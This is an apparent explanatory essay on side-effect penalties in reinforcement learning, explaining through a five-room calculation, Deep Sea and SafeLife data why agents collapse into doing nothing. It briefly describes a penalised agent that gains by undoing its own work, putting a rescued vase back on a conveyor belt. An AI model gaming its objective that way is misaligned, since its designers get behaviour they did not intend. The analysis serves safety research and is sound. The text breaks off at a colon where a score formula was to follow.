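# Why early exploration makes doing nothing an attractor under side-effect penalties

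## Side-effect penalties, the no-op action and exploration

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and shifts towards behaviour that earns more of them. The rewards usually cover little besides the task. An agent rewarded for carrying a box across a room has no incentive to steer around a vase, because breaking it doesn't reduce the reward. Researchers call this kind of damage a side effect. A common remedy is to subtract a side-effect penalty from the task reward for changes the agent makes to its surroundings.

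An agent trained with a side-effect penalty quite often learns to stand still, which avoids side effects but leaves the task undone. Sometimes standing still is the best answer to the problem as the designer posed it, because the penalty outweighs any reward the task could give. In other cases there is a good way of doing the task, such as a path around the vase, but the agent never learns it during training. The agent's behaviour looks the same in both cases, but they need different repairs.

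### The penalty and its baseline

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward at step $t$ as

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \lambda \cdot d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1})$$

where $s_t$ is the state of the environment, $a_t$ the agent's action and $r$ the task reward. The deviation measure $d$ gives the distance between the state that actually follows, $s_{t+1}$, and a baseline state $s'_{t+1}$ that stands for an undisturbed world. The penalty weight $\lambda$ (they write $\beta$) sets how much side effects count against the task. A well-chosen $\lambda$ lets an agent break eggs for an omelette, where the reward is large, and still makes it walk around a vase that would save it only a step or two. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, find this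 structure underneath most of the proposals in the field, and *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) still builds on a version of it.

Proposals differ over $d$. Some measure how many states the agent can no longer reach, while the attainable utility penalty measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue a set of other goals. The choice of baseline matters more for explaining why agents stand still, and it depends on the no-op, the action of doing nothing for one step. Taking the no-op has the same effect as switching the agent off for that step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly with some randomness, and the no-op policy chooses the no-op at every step.

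The simplest baseline is the world's starting state. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced a grid game for studying side effects, uses this one. A second baseline, inaction from the start, is the state the world would now be in if the agent had never acted. The third, stepwise inaction, is the state the world would be in if the agent had acted as it did up to the previous step and then done nothing in the latest one.

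Take a room with a ticking clock and a vase, and let $d$ count the objects that differ from the baseline. An episode, meaning one complete attempt at the task, lasts ten steps. These are the total penalties for two kinds of agent:

| Baseline | Agent never acts | Agent breaks the vase at step 3, then stands still |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | $10\lambda$ | $18\lambda$ |
| Inaction from the start | $0$ | $8\lambda$ |
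| Stepwise inaction | $0$ | $\lambda$ |

Under the starting-state baseline, even an agent that never acts receives a penalty at every step, because the clock hands move on their own. The effect is stronger in the Sushi environment of Krakovna and colleagues, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a customer, so the starting arrangement becomes unreachable whatever the agent does. If $d$ measures only whether the agent can get back to the start, the penalty stays at its maximum throughout, even if the agent stands still. Reaching the goal ends the episode and its penalties, so the penalty if anything favours reaching it sooner.

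Using inaction from the start as the baseline removes the penalty for the clock but keeps the one for the vase, which gives the agent a reason to undo its own work. In another test, the task is to lift a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. The agent therefore learns to collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

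Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced stepwise inaction to get rid of that incentive. The agent pays for each effect once, when it acts. The fix also makes the no-op free, always and exactly. Suppose the agent takes the no-op in state $s_t$. The baseline is the state that follows from $s_t$ under the no-op, which is the very state the agent is now in, and the deviation of a state from itself is zero. In the attainable utility version the cancellation shows in the formula. The penalty for action $a$ is a sum of terms

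$$|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|$$

where $\varnothing$ is the no-op and $Q_i(s,a)$ is how well the agent could still do at goal $i$ after taking $a$. Put $a = \varnothing$ and every term vanishes. Some versions also look ahead, to catch effects that arrive late, by imagining a run of further no-ops from both states. Those two imagined futures coincide as well.

So under stepwise inaction, doing nothing is guaranteed a penalty of zero at every step, whatever the agent has broken before. Inaction from the start gives the same guarantee only if the agent has changed nothing so far. An action with no penalty can still cause harm. For example, a self-driving car will likely crash if its controller does nothing on a highway, but under stepwise inaction the controller receives no penalty for the crash.

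### How the agent learns what to do

The agent is after the return, the sum of rewards and penalties over an episode with later ones discounted:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ after any penalty, and the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2025), with $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 at the outset if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. A penalty on the first step is not discounted.

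The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from it under a given policy. The value of an action, written $Q(s,a)$, is the expected return from taking $a$ in state $s$ and then following that policy. The agent has to estimate these values. Its estimates start as more or less arbitrary guesses and improve only where it has experience.

Q-learning is one way of improving them. After taking action $a$ in state $s$, receiving reward $r$ and landing in state $s'$, the agent nudges its estimate:

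$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ scales each update. The term in brackets is the difference between the old estimate and the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. Policy-gradient methods instead adjust the policy's action probabilities directly, raising the probability of actions that preceded better returns than usual and lowering the probability of actions that preceded worse ones.

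Q-learning is an off-policy method because the $\max$ in its formula estimates how well the agent could do by choosing the best action from then on, even if the agent is currently behaving differently. An on-policy method estimates how well the agent will do if it keeps behaving as it does now, mistakes included. Sarsa, the on-policy counterpart of Q-learning, uses the next action the agent actually takes instead of the best one. Ordinary policy-gradient methods are also on-policy.

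Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, built an environment where off-policy and on-policy learners behave differently. The agent earns 50 for reaching a gold coin and can earn 5 more by first drinking a flask of whisky. After drinking, it acts at random nine times out of ten. An off-policy learner values the state after the drink as if it could still walk straight to the gold, so drinking appears to add 5 with no downside. An on-policy learner takes the random actions into account and learns to avoid the flask.

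The on-policy learner's caution is sensible in that example, but it works against the task in a room full of vases with a side-effect penalty. The learner's value estimate for walking towards the goal includes the penalties for all the vases it would knock over at its present level of skill, whereas it would break none by never setting out.

Early in training, the agent acts with almost no skill, partly by design. An agent that always took the action with the highest current estimate would never learn about the others, so designers add exploration noise, which is randomness that makes the agent try actions it does not currently prefer. Under the ε-greedy rule, the agent picks a random action with probability ε and the action with the highest estimate otherwise, so at ε = 1 its policy is purely random. Policy-gradient agents usually explore by sampling from their own action probabilities.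 When an action is a quantity, such as the force on a motor, designers can add random noise to it.

Agents usually take the most random actions early in training. Krakovna and colleagues lower ε steadily from 1 to 0 over 9,000 episodes and then run 1,000 more without exploration. Turner and colleagues have the agent act entirely at random for 4,000 episodes and then with ε = 0.2 for another 2,000. The agent therefore causes most of its side effects before it has learned much. If the task reward is sparse, meaning that the agent receives it only at rare events such as reaching the goal, the agent can incur many penalties before its first reward.

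Whether this does lasting harm depends on how the agent explores. Under those schedules the agent keeps moving at random for thousands of episodes however bad its estimates look, and in a small grid it will eventually reach the goal by chance. Turner and colleagues prove that Q-learning with their penalty converges to the right values with probability 1, but the proof assumes that the agent never permanently stops trying any action. A policy-gradient agent that explores only through its own action probabilities has no such guarantee, because an update that makes moving less likely also makes exploring less likely.

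### Two reasons for standing still

Suppose the baseline is stepwise inaction and the task pays nothing to an idle agent. The no-op policy then has a return of exactly zero. Some other policy earns a discounted task reward $R$ and causes a total discounted deviation $D$, so its penalised return is $R - \lambda D$. It beats doing nothing whenever

$$\lambda < \frac{R}{D}$$

With Murphy's figure of 0.86 for a goal 15 steps away and an unavoidable deviation of 0.5, acting is better than doing nothing for any $\lambda$ below about 1.7. Above that, the no-op policy is optimal if no route has a smaller deviation. An agent that ends up idle in that case has learned the optimal policy, and a better learning algorithm would only make it learn that policy faster.

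In the gridworld experiments in *Conservative Agency*, reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, so the agent can no longer pursue any of the other goals. The scaling makes the penalty for that loss exactly $\lambda$, so finishing is worth $1 - \lambda$, or 0.33 at the default weight of 0.67. Once $\lambda$ exceeds 1, the agent never finishes, which is optimal because finishing has negative value.

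Even fairly careful designers can end up in this region. Lindner and colleagues say that a common way to set $\lambda$ is to start high and lower it until the agent behaves as desired. They warn that this search may jump straight from a weight that produces inaction to one that permits damage. The problem is worse in chaotic environments, where almost any movement changes a great deal, so a weight that limits real damage also penalizes ordinary activity.

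Now suppose that some policy completes the task without disturbing anything, so that $D$ is zero for it. Then no value of $\lambda$, however large, can make the no-op policy the best one. If the agent still learns to stand still, the learning has failed. This failure is no-op collapse, in which training ends in a policy that does nothing, or that stays where it incurs no penalty, although a better policy exists. It is likely if the no-op policy is an attractor, a policy towards which learning updates push the agent from nearby policies. The no-op policy can be an attractor without being optimal.

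Work on the design of penalties mostly leaves this aside. Lindner and colleagues consider only side effects that would remain even with an oracle that finds the optimal policy, and *Conservative Agency* likewise concerns the consequences of optimal policies. That is a reasonable way to study what a penalty rewards, but it assumes that the agent finds the optimal policy. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) comes closer. It explains that when $\lambda$ is too large, the agent "won't have time to adapt its current policy" and chooses inaction to escape the penalty. This is a problem of learning, because if the no-op policy were optimal, more time to adapt would not lead the agent away from it.

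Results tuned for performance can hide the difference. For each penalty and environment, Krakovna and colleagues try eight weights between 0.1 and 300 and keep the one with the best average performance at the end of training. This compares penalties fairly at their best, but it also drops any weight at which the agent ended up idle, whatever the cause.

*Advice for applying Machine Learning*, a Stanford lecture by Ng, describes a simple test for whether a learning algorithm or its cost function is at fault. The example is a helicopter controller that was trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator and flies worse than a human pilot. If the controller flies badly in the simulator too, the test compares it with the pilot on the cost function that the algorithm was supposed to minimise. If the pilot has the lower cost, the algorithm has failed to minimise the function. If the pilot's cost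 is the same or higher, the cost function is at fault, because it rates bad flying at least as highly as good flying.

To find out why an agent stays idle, the designer can take a policy known to be good, such as a hand-written route around the vases, and compare its penalised return with the return of doing nothing, using the same $\lambda$, baseline and discount factor as in training. If the good policy scores higher, the no-op policy is not optimal, and the problem is in the learning. If it scores lower, idleness scores higher under the objective than behaviour the designer wants, and the weight or the penalty needs to change. A lower score is slightly weaker evidence about optimality, because a policy that nobody has thought of might still beat doing nothing.

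The comparison has to leave out exploration noise. A careful route between vases may score well when the agent follows it exactly but worse than doing nothing when every fifth step is random, and an on-policy agent learns from the second score. This gap between a policy's value without noise and its score during exploration can start no-op collapse. The rest of the discussion is about that collapse, rather than penalties that are simply too heavy.

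## A worked example: five rooms, one safe route

This example shows no-op collapse in a problem small enough to solve by hand. An agent stands at a door. It can do nothing, which ends the episode with a return of 0, or enter a row of five rooms. Each room offers four moves. One is safe and leads to the next room. The other three each break a vase, which incurs a penalty of $c = 0.1$ and ends the episode. Five safe moves in a row earn a task reward of $R = 1$. Rewards are not discounted, so an episode can only return 1, 0 or −0.1.

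The side-effect penalty $c$ is the penalty weight $\lambda$ times the deviation that a broken vase causes. The safe route breaks nothing, so an agent that ends up staying outside has failed to learn, whatever the value of $\lambda$. All the figures for the five rooms are calculated from these rules, not measured in a training run.

Researchers often use chains like this to study exploration. *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017) describes one in which a wrong action ends the episode and only the last of $N$ states gives a reward. With two actions per state, an agent acting at random reaches the end with probability $2^{-(N-1)}$, so the number of episodes it needs grows exponentially with $N$. The five-room example adds a penalty for the wrong move and lets the agent choose not to go through a door.

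### What entering is worth to an unskilled agent

Suppose the agent picks its moves inside the rooms at random. With $k$ rooms left, it finishes the route with probability $(1/4)^k$ and otherwise breaks a vase somewhere along the way. Its value at that point is

$$V_k = \left(\tfrac14\right)^k R - \left[1-\left(\tfrac14\right)^k\right]c = 1.1\left(\tfrac14\right)^k - 0.1$$

| Rooms left | Chance of finishing | Value to a random agent |
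|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 1,024 | −0.0989 |
| 4 | 1 in 256 | −0.0957 |
| 3 | 1 in 64 | −0.0828 |
| 2 | 1 in 16 | −0.0313 |
| 1 | 1 in 4 | 0.1750 |

With all five rooms ahead, entering is worth −0.099 to the random agent, so it does better by staying outside. This is the correct on-policy value for that agent, although an agent that knew the safe route would earn 1 by entering.

A random agent needs 1,024 entries on average to finish the route once, and 37% of such agents still have no success after 1,024 entries. Until the first success, every entry returns exactly −0.1, whether it ends at the first vase or gets through four rooms and breaks a vase in the fifth. A method that learns from the returns of whole episodes therefore can't tell safe moves from wrong ones. The returns differ only at the door, where staying gives 0 and entering gives −0.1, so all the agent can learn from them is not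 to enter.

Without the penalty, the same agent would have learned nothing from its failures. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) describes a similar chain, with four actions per state and a single reward at the end. Under random exploration, sampled gradient estimates there are zero unless the agent reaches the goal, which is exponentially unlikely. With $c = 0$, an agent at our door would therefore keep entering half the time, and would find the reward after 2,048 episodes on average. The penalty makes the gradient nonzero before the agent finds the reward, and that gradient pushes it away from the rooms.

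How skilled does the agent have to be before entering pays? If it makes the safe move with probability $q$ in every room, entering is worth $q^5R - (1-q^5)c$, which is positive when

$$q > \left(\frac{c}{R+c}\right)^{1/5} = \left(\frac{1}{11}\right)^{1/5} \approx 0.62$$

The agent starts at 0.25, and all the practice it needs to reach 0.62 must come from entries that lose on average.

Because of the fifth root, this threshold falls slowly as the penalty shrinks. Cutting $c$ tenfold, to 0.01, lowers it only to 0.40. A random agent would break even only if the penalty fell to $1/1023$, about a thousandth of the task reward. Lengthening the route raises the threshold. With $c = 0.1$, it is 0.09 for a single room, where even a random agent gains by entering, and 0.79 for ten rooms.

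Exploration noise can push an agent below the threshold even if it already knows the safe route. If it acts ε-greedily, it still makes a wrong move with probability $\tfrac34\varepsilon$ in each room. At ε = 0.2, it gets through all five rooms 44% of the time, and the on-policy value of entering is 0.39 instead of 1. That value becomes negative once ε exceeds about 0.51.

artint.info's *On-Policy Learning*, a textbook chapter, has a numerical case of the same reversal. Its agent can go up or right from the starting state, and going up leads to a place where random steps are dangerous. Q-learning puts going up at 23.28 and going right at 19.48. Sarsa, the on-policy learner, still slightly favours up when 10% of the steps are random, by 13.95 to 13.04. With 20% random steps it favours right, by 9.27 to 7.90. In both the textbook case and the five rooms, Sarsa's answer is the right one for an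 agent that will go on exploring at that rate for good. It is a poor guide for one whose exploration will soon end.

### The gradient at the door and in the rooms

A negative value at the door would do little harm if the agent's skill inside the rooms grew faster than its reluctance to enter. The policy gradient shows how the two compare. A softmax policy keeps a number $\theta$ for each action, its preference, and chooses an action with probability proportional to $e^{\theta}$. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* derives the gradient for such a policy. Without discounting it is

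$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial \theta_{s,a}} = d(s)\,\pi(a|s)\,A(s,a)$$

Here $d(s)$ is the expected number of visits to state $s$ in an episode, and $\pi(a|s)$ is the probability of choosing action $a$ there. The advantage $A(s,a)$ is the value of the action minus the average value of that state under the current policy.

The agent initially enters half the time and chooses uniformly among the moves in each room. It visits the door once per episode. Entering is worth −0.0989 and the average value at the door is half of that, so the advantage of entering is −0.0495. Multiplying this by the probability of entering, ½, gives a gradient of −0.0247.

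Half the episodes reach the first room, where the agent makes the safe move with probability ¼. That move raises its value from $V_5$ to $V_4$, an advantage of 0.0032, so the gradient towards it is $\tfrac12 \times \tfrac14 \times 0.0032 = 0.0004$. The gradient away from the door is about 61 times as large. A random agent reaches each deeper room a quarter as often as the one before, but the advantage of the safe move there is four times as large, so the gradient towards the safe move is 0.0004 in every room.

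These are exact gradients. The agent isn't unlucky in its samples, and averaging over more episodes would leave the ratio as it is.

Once the agent enters less often, both gradients shrink, because both contain the probability of entering, $p$. In the rooms $p$ comes in through $d(s)$, since the agent must enter before it can visit a room. At the door it is $\pi(a|s)$ itself. It makes sense, then, to measure progress by entries instead of episodes. Let $x$ be the learning rate times the expected number of entries so far. By symmetry $q$ is the same in all five rooms, and following the exact gradient in small steps gives

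$$\frac{dq}{dx} = \tfrac43 (R+c)\, q^6 (1-q)^2$$

Starting at $q = 0.25$, this reaches the break-even value of 0.62 at $x \approx 298$, or nearly 3,000 entries with a learning rate of 0.1. Meanwhile, the preference for entering falls and the preference for staying rises. By the break-even point each has moved by about 27, which leaves a probability of entering of roughly 3 in $10^{24}$. This probability doesn't depend on the learning rate, because smaller steps slow the agent's learning to stay out and its learning inside the rooms equally.

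Doing nothing is therefore an attractor in practice, even though exact gradients would in principle lead the agent back out after an extremely long time. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* proves that softmax policy gradient finds the optimal policy, and *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) adds a rate of convergence. Both assume starting states spread widely enough that even a bad policy visits every state. That assumption fails here because the agent always starts at the door. If some episodes began in the last room, a random agent would succeed there one time in four, and it could learn the route backwards from the end.

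Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, call a closely related effect self-trapping. They study a single choice among several options, for which the formula above reduces to probability times advantage. Once a policy has settled on a mediocre option, the preference for the best option grows only in proportion to its tiny probability. Worse options lower the average reward, which gives the mediocre option a positive advantage and reinforces it. In their example, the options give rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1, and the agent starts with a probability of 1% on the best option and 94% on the worst. Ordinary policy gradient needs more than 7,000 iterations to escape the wrong options, again with exact gradients.

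The wrong moves in the five rooms all lower the average return from entering, so staying outside, with its return of 0, looks good by comparison.

### Fewer entries, fewer corrections

Real agents learn from samples, so we follow the effect of a falling $p$ episode by episode. REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, changes each preference after an episode in proportion to the episode's return. Let a single preference $\theta$ set the probability of entering, $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, and let the learning rate $\alpha$ be 0.1, so that $\alpha c = 0.01$. An episode spent outside returns 0, so it leaves $\theta$ unchanged. An entry that breaks a vase lowers $\theta$ by $0.01(1-p)$.

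Before the first success, the updates barely change the agent's behaviour inside the rooms. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) explain in *Beyond variance reduction* that a negative return lowers the probability of whichever action the agent sampled. A safe move therefore becomes less likely whenever the agent breaks a vase later on. Since every entry returns the same −0.1, these changes cancel on average. After 1,024 entries, the probability of a given move in the first room has typically drifted by only about 0.035 from its starting value of 0.25. Treating the agent's moves in the rooms as random until the first success is therefore a fair simplification.

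Write $u = -\theta$ for the agent's reluctance to enter. After $n$ failed entries it satisfies, to a close approximation,

$$u + 1 - e^{-u} = 0.01\,n$$

Each further entry takes $1 + e^{u}$ episodes on average, and these waits add up to an expected total of $100\,(2u + e^{u} - e^{-u})$ episodes.

| Failed entries | Chance of entering | Episodes needed | Episodes at fixed even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
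| 100 | 0.36 | 230 | 200 |
| 200 | 0.22 | 590 | 400 |
| 500 | 0.018 | 6,400 | 1,000 |
| 710 | 0.0022 | 46,000 | 1,420 |
| 1,024 | 0.0001 | 1.03 million | 2,048 |

For the first couple of hundred entries, the learning agent hardly falls behind an agent that enters with a fixed probability of one half. After that the gap widens fast. A random agent needs 1,024 entries on average for one success. The learning agent takes about a million episodes to make that many entries, while the fixed-probability agent takes about 2,048.

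Half of the runs have their first success within 710 entries, or about 46,000 episodes. But the average wait for a first success is infinite, because each failed entry lengthens the next wait by about 1%, while the chance that a run still has no success shrinks by only 0.1% per entry.

These numbers depend a good deal on the details of the policy. Many programs keep separate preferences for entering and for staying, and each failed entry changes both, so the gap between them grows twice as fast. In that case, 1,024 entries take about 14 billion episodes.

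A single success does not rescue the agent either. It raises $\theta$ by about 0.1, which undoes ten failed entries out of a thousand. It also raises the probability of the safe move in each room from 0.25 to 0.27, which cuts the expected number of entries needed for the next success from 1,024 to about 700. But an agent that needed 1,024 entries for its first success now enters only about once in 10,000 episodes.

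Chung and colleagues trace this kind of failure to a vicious cycle in on-policy sampling, where a bad update makes the policy worse and the worse policy collects worse data for the next update. They prove that forced sampling, which keeps the agent trying every action with some minimum probability, breaks the cycle in one-step choice problems. That minimum may shrink over time, but more slowly than $1/\sqrt{t}$. Each sample also needs a correction for how likely the current policy would have been to choose that action.

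If the agent always had at least a 5% chance of entering at the door, it would need at most about 20,000 episodes to make the 1,024 entries. Lowering the learning rate helps less. Chung and colleagues prove that ordinary policy gradient eventually converges on a two-option problem, but in their experiments the policy can still get stuck near the worse option.

*Ray Interference* (2019) gives a similar explanation for plateaus, which are long stretches of training without progress. In its small test problems, the plateaus depend on the current policy generating the training data, and they disappear when the agent collects data by acting uniformly at random.

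### Q-learning in the same rooms

Q-learning, applied to the same problem, keeps a separate estimate for every action in every room, all starting at zero. Its updates use the value of the best next move, so a failed entry changes its estimates differently.

Suppose the agent makes the safe move in the first room and then breaks a vase in the second. REINFORCE counts the −0.1 against both moves, while Q-learning counts it only against the move that broke the vase. The safe move earned nothing and led to a room whose best move still has an estimate of zero, so its own estimate stays at zero. However many vases the agent breaks, the safe move in the first room keeps an estimate of zero or more, so the estimate for entering never falls below the estimate for staying. This holds even if the agent acts entirely at random, whereas Sarsa would then settle on −0.099 for entering.

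The search is also short. After one try, a wrong move has a negative estimate, so a greedy agent, which always takes the action with the highest estimate, avoids it from then on. Each of the five rooms has three wrong moves, so the agent can make at most 15 mistakes before only the safe route is left. Each completed route carries the reward back one more step, starting from the last room, and it takes six completions to reach the door. After at most 21 entries, entering has a positive estimate and the agent always enters. If the agent tosses a coin at the door while the two options are tied, this takes at most 42 episodes on average.

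REINFORCE and Q-learning face the same problem with the same penalty, and both start with no knowledge and act at random. REINFORCE may need a million episodes to see the reward once, while Q-learning solves the task within a few dozen. This is mostly because Q-learning bases the value of entering a room on the best move available there, and an untried move, which starts at a value of zero, counts as harmless until the agent tries it.

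### When the safe route has a cost of its own

So far, a skilled agent could avoid the penalty entirely. Suppose now that the safe moves also disturb something, such as dust on the floor, and each incurs a penalty of 0.02. Every route now carries some penalty, however skilled the agent, but the perfect route still earns $1 - 5 \times 0.02 = 0.9$, so doing nothing remains a poor policy.

A greedy Q-learner fails almost at once. On its first four entries it tries each of the first room's four moves once, because untried moves are still valued at zero and the ones it has tried have negative estimates. All four estimates are then negative, even the safe move's, because that move gave a reward of −0.02 and led to a room valued at zero. On the fifth entry, the update for entering uses the highest of these four values, and the estimate for entering drops below zero. Staying outside now has the higher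 estimate, so the agent never enters again.

The agent has about a 1 in 128 chance of finishing the route during those five entries. Even if it does, it still stops entering, because the reward has so far raised only its estimate for the last room's safe move.

The collapse is easier to reverse than the one under REINFORCE, provided the agent keeps exploring. With ε = 0.1, it still enters by chance once in 20 episodes. With a learning rate of 1, which suits a problem without randomness, its estimate for the safe move never falls below −0.08, while its estimate for breaking a vase is −0.1. Once inside, the agent therefore greedily chooses the safe move and searches the later rooms, and it comes to prefer entering within a few hundred episodes. If the designer has already reduced ε to zero, the agent stays outside permanently.

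The best-known published problem of this kind, Deep Sea, is much harsher. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) places the agent in the top left corner of an $N \times N$ grid. Each step takes it down one row and either left or right. A chest in the bottom right corner, which the agent can reach only by going right at every step, holds either a treasure worth 1 or a bomb worth $-1$. Each step right carries a penalty of $0.01/N$, and steps left carry none. If there is treasure, the best policy returns 0.99, because the penalties total only 0.01.

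Osband and colleagues work out how long different agents take to learn the best policy:

| Way of exploring | Expected episodes |
|---|---|
| Always follow the current best guess | Never learns |
| Add random actions to the best guess | Order of $2^N$ |
| Assume the best about whatever is still unknown | Order of $N$ |

With $N = 50$, $2^N$ is about $10^{15}$ episodes. The agent that follows its best guess never learns because, until it opens the chest, the treasure and bomb cancel out in its estimate, leaving only the negative reward for moving. Later versions remove the bomb, but the difficulty remains. *Space-sampled Value Decay* (2026) notes that until the agent finds the treasure, the negative reward for moving makes going left look optimal everywhere. Deep Sea's reward is deceptive in that following the small rewards along the way leads the agent away from the best policy, as *Behaviour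 Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a collection of diagnostic tests, also warns.

A little random exploration is enough in the five rooms but not in Deep Sea. In the rooms, the agent can opt out without penalty only at the door. One random choice gets it inside, where the safe move has the lowest penalty. In Deep Sea, it can opt out without penalty at every step, so it needs an unbroken run of random steps to the right, each against its current preference. A side-effect penalty with the stepwise inaction baseline is closer to Deep Sea in this respect, because the no-op is penalty-free at every step, so the five rooms probably understate the problem.

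The starting values matter too. Agents that explore ε-greedily fail on Deep Sea, but according to *Strategically Efficient Exploration in Competitive Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), agents with optimistic starting values solve it reliably.

Penalising every action can encourage exploration. In *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, Koenig and Simmons (1996) prove this for agents that must search for a goal. Earlier work had found that an uninformed agent could need exponentially long to reach the goal, but they show that the search becomes tractable if the designer penalises every action or changes the starting values. Under such a penalty, actions the agent has already taken look worse than ones it hasn't tried, so it explores. The same thing happens inside the five rooms, where penalties steer the agent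 towards untried moves. This effect fails at the door because one option there carries no penalty, however often the agent takes it.

### The two conditions and the limits of the example

When doing nothing incurs no penalty and the agent has not yet found the reward, either of two conditions in the five rooms leads it to collapse into doing nothing. The first is on-policy valuation, where a learner that values entering by its own clumsy behaviour retreats even if a skilled agent would incur no penalty. The second is a penalty that the route itself cannot avoid. In that case, even a learner that values entering by the best available moves rates it below doing nothing, at least until continued exploration corrects the estimate. A policy-gradient agent facing an unavoidable penalty meets both conditions.

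Designers can check for each condition. The learning algorithm determines whether valuation is on-policy. To check the penalty, designers can add up the penalties along a good route under the chosen baseline. That total will seldom be exactly zero with a deviation measure as sensitive as the attainable utility penalty, which reacts to small changes in what the agent could do next.

The example leaves out several things that matter in practice, including parameter sharing. Q-learning does well here because its table keeps a separate number for every move, so breaking one vase doesn't change the estimates of untried moves. A neural network shares its parameters between situations, so a few broken vases may lower its estimates for moves it has never made. In the test problems of *Ray Interference*, sharing parameters also widens the range of starting points from which learning runs into a plateau.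 Sharing could just as well help, if the network learns a rule such as "keep away from vases" in the first room and applies it in the other four. Trained networks can fail under an avoidable penalty, as *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) found on a task called MysteryPath.

The rooms are also deterministic, so the safe move always works. If it instead broke a vase 5% of the time, the agent could no longer be sure of avoiding the penalty, but the route would still be worth $1.1 \times 0.95^5 - 0.1 = 0.75$ to an agent that knows it. During learning, though, one slip would give the safe move the same negative estimate as a wrong one. If the agent had already tried the other three moves, its estimate for entering would become negative too.

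The example also assumes that the penalty immediately follows the wrong move. Suppose instead that a wrong move in the first room only makes a vase wobble, and it falls while the agent is in the third room. If the agent can't see the wobble, Q-learning counts the penalty against the agent's move in the third room, which may well be the safe one. The search in the example took only 15 mistakes because each penalty counted against the move that caused it.

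Finally, the agent starts out with no knowledge of which moves are safe. An agent that began with a 70% chance of making the safe move in each room would gain 0.085 on average by entering, so the gradient at the door would favor entering. This may be part of the reason a penalty helped in *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026). The experiment used PPO, a common policy-gradient method, to train two agents from the same pretrained language model. One received a penalty of a fortieth of the success reward for actions that the environment does not allow. That agent explored more broadly during training, and its success rate rose above the other agent's after the first 50 training steps. A pretrained model is presumably already more likely to choose commands that make sense. It can also avoid the penalty by choosing a permitted command, so the penalty is less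 likely to teach it to give up the task.

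## SafeLife: agents penalised for disturbing their surroundings

SafeLife tests side-effect penalties on a much larger scale than the five rooms. Its agents use neural networks, and its levels have far too many states to list in a table. Wainwright and Eckersley built it at the non-profit Partnership on AI and describe it in *SafeLife 1.0*. Their agents mostly stopped completing their tasks when the penalty was heavy. This could be a sensible response to the penalty or a failure of learning, and the published numbers help distinguish the two.

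### The game and its tasks

The game takes place on a grid of cells that follow the rules of Conway's Game of Life. Each cell is alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive. A live cell dies if it has fewer than two live neighbours or more than three. Some patterns stay still, some oscillate, and some collapse or spread chaotically after a small disturbance.

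The agent walks around the grid and can create or destroy life in a neighbouring cell. It also freezes the cells next to it, so a lone live cell survives only while the agent stands beside it.

In append levels, the agent earns three points for each live cell it adds to a blue goal square. In prune levels, it earns one point for each red cell it removes. In both, it loses those points if its work is undone. Navigation levels give one point for reaching the exit, and the route passes through fragile green patterns or sturdy yellow ones. Green patterns also appear in the append and prune levels, where they have no effect on the reward. Some levels contain spawners, which randomly create yellow life nearby at every step. In the test levels for append and prune, the agent has to do half its task before it can leave. In every level, the agent fails if it has not left after 1,000 steps.

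Wainwright and Eckersley measure side effects by comparing the green cells after an episode with those in a copy of the level that ran for the same length of time without the agent. They use this measure only for testing.

### A penalty on every changed cell

Training used a cruder penalty. The agent loses λ when a cell changes from its starting value and gets λ back if the cell returns to it. Cells that hold the agent or its goals are exempt. In levels without spawners, nothing moves until the agent interferes, so standing still incurs no penalty.

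Wainwright and Eckersley trained their agents with PPO, a policy-gradient method, and gradually raised the penalty to its full weight during training. At first the agents could leave a level without doing any of the task, but later they had to complete up to 30% of it. The table gives averages over 100 test levels, each played ten times. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Levels | λ | Share of task done | Steps | Green side effects | Benchmark score |
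|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Append, still | 0 | 0.48 | 499 | 0.35 | −21 |
| | 1.0 | 0.42 | 773 | 0.21 | −5 |
| | 2.0 | 0.27 | 978 | 0.13 | −5 |
| Prune, still | 0 | 0.76 | 69 | 0.27 | 26 |
| | 1.0 | 0.70 | 153 | 0.19 | 36 |
| | 2.0 | 0.53 | 562 | 0.10 | 31 |
| Append, spawners | 0 | 0.48 | 867 | 0.27 | −15 |
| | 1.0 | 0.29 | 996 | 0.23 | −24 |
| | 1.5 | 0.03 | 1,001 | 0.07 | −12 |
| Prune, spawners | 0 | 0.76 | 131 | 0.28 | 23 |
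| | 0.5 | 0.70 | 988 | 0.23 | 7 |
| | 1.0 | 0.29 | 998 | 0.10 | 2 |
| | 1.5 | 0.01 | 1,001 | 0.01 | −1 |

The formula for the score comes from Partnership on AI's *SafeLife*, the web page of a later benchmark competition:

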